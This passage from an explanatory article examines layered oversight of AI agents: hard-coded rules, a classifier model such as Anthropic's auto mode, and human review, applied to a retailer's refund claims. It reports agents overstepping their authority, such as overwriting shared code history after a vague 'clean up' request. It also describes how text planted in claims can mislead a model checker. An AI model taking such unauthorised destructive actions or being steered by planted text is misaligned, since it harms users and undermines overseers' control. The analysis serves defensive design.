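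Even when programmers use it, the classifier often makes errors of judgement. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that had got through and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. A service log entry in a repairer's report could mislead a checker similarly, because it looks like the evidence that the refund rule requires.

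Model judges and people can also read the same permission differently. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a test of whether agents exceed their authority, used a model as the judge. The model agreed with a human on 97% of the authorisation judgements in a small check, but it could treat background information as permission where the person read it more narrowly. The limits of "suitable for interview" are much less clear than the limits of permission. Two models that agree about a candidate may only share a preference, and no later event would prove them wrong the way a deleted file can for a judgement about permission.

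A second model is more useful for questions about the document that have definite answers. It can look for text addressed to the software instead of the employer, a summary that mentions something absent from the page, or two dates that contradict each other. An organisation can test these abilities with planted cases, because it knows the right answers. It can't do the same for a general judgement about which of two honest applicants is better.

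### Software first, then a model, then a person

Several companies already combine the three kinds of check. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands outright and let the classifier judge the rest. Before auto mode existed, one of them built a system in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Gusto restricts what its agents can reach before the classifier judges anything. An engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers and published their accounts, which show that the design is workable but include no error rates, so they don't show how much harm it prevents.

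For the retailer, ordinary code would first refuse anything that nobody should approve, such as a refund to a new bank account. It would also send the clerk every claim above £500 and every claim that depends on a date supplied only by the customer. A model would then check the remaining claims and could send more of them to the clerk. It could not release a claim that the code had sent her, so text that persuaded the model would not help the customer avoid her review of those claims.

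The clerk's power to release held claims matters more than it may seem. If the model holds a share *m* of the manipulated claims and she stops a share *h* of those, together they stop only

*m* × *h*

If a model holds 83% of bad claims for review, the rate that the early version of auto mode achieved, and a clerk stops 60% of those, only about 50% of bad claims are stopped. Refusing every held claim would stop the full 83%, but it would also refuse every honest customer whom the model had flagged by mistake. The clerk therefore helps only if she can find information that wasn't available to the model, because if she only rereads the model's input, her approvals mostly undo its work.

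The model's settings determine how much of her queue is manipulated. Suppose ten of 1,000 claims are manipulated and the model makes errors at the rates Anthropic measured in programming. The full two-stage check would send her about eight manipulated claims and four honest ones. The fast filter alone would send her nine manipulated claims and 84 honest ones. It would catch one more manipulated claim, but only about a tenth of her queue would be manipulated. When cancerous cells appeared in that proportion, the students in the experiment by Epping and colleagues missed half of them.

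Error rates on claims are probably higher than those, because false statements in claims are harder to spot than dangerous commands. The retailer can measure the model's error rates with the same planted claims it uses to test its clerks. The random draw should then cover the claims that both the code and the model would have paid.
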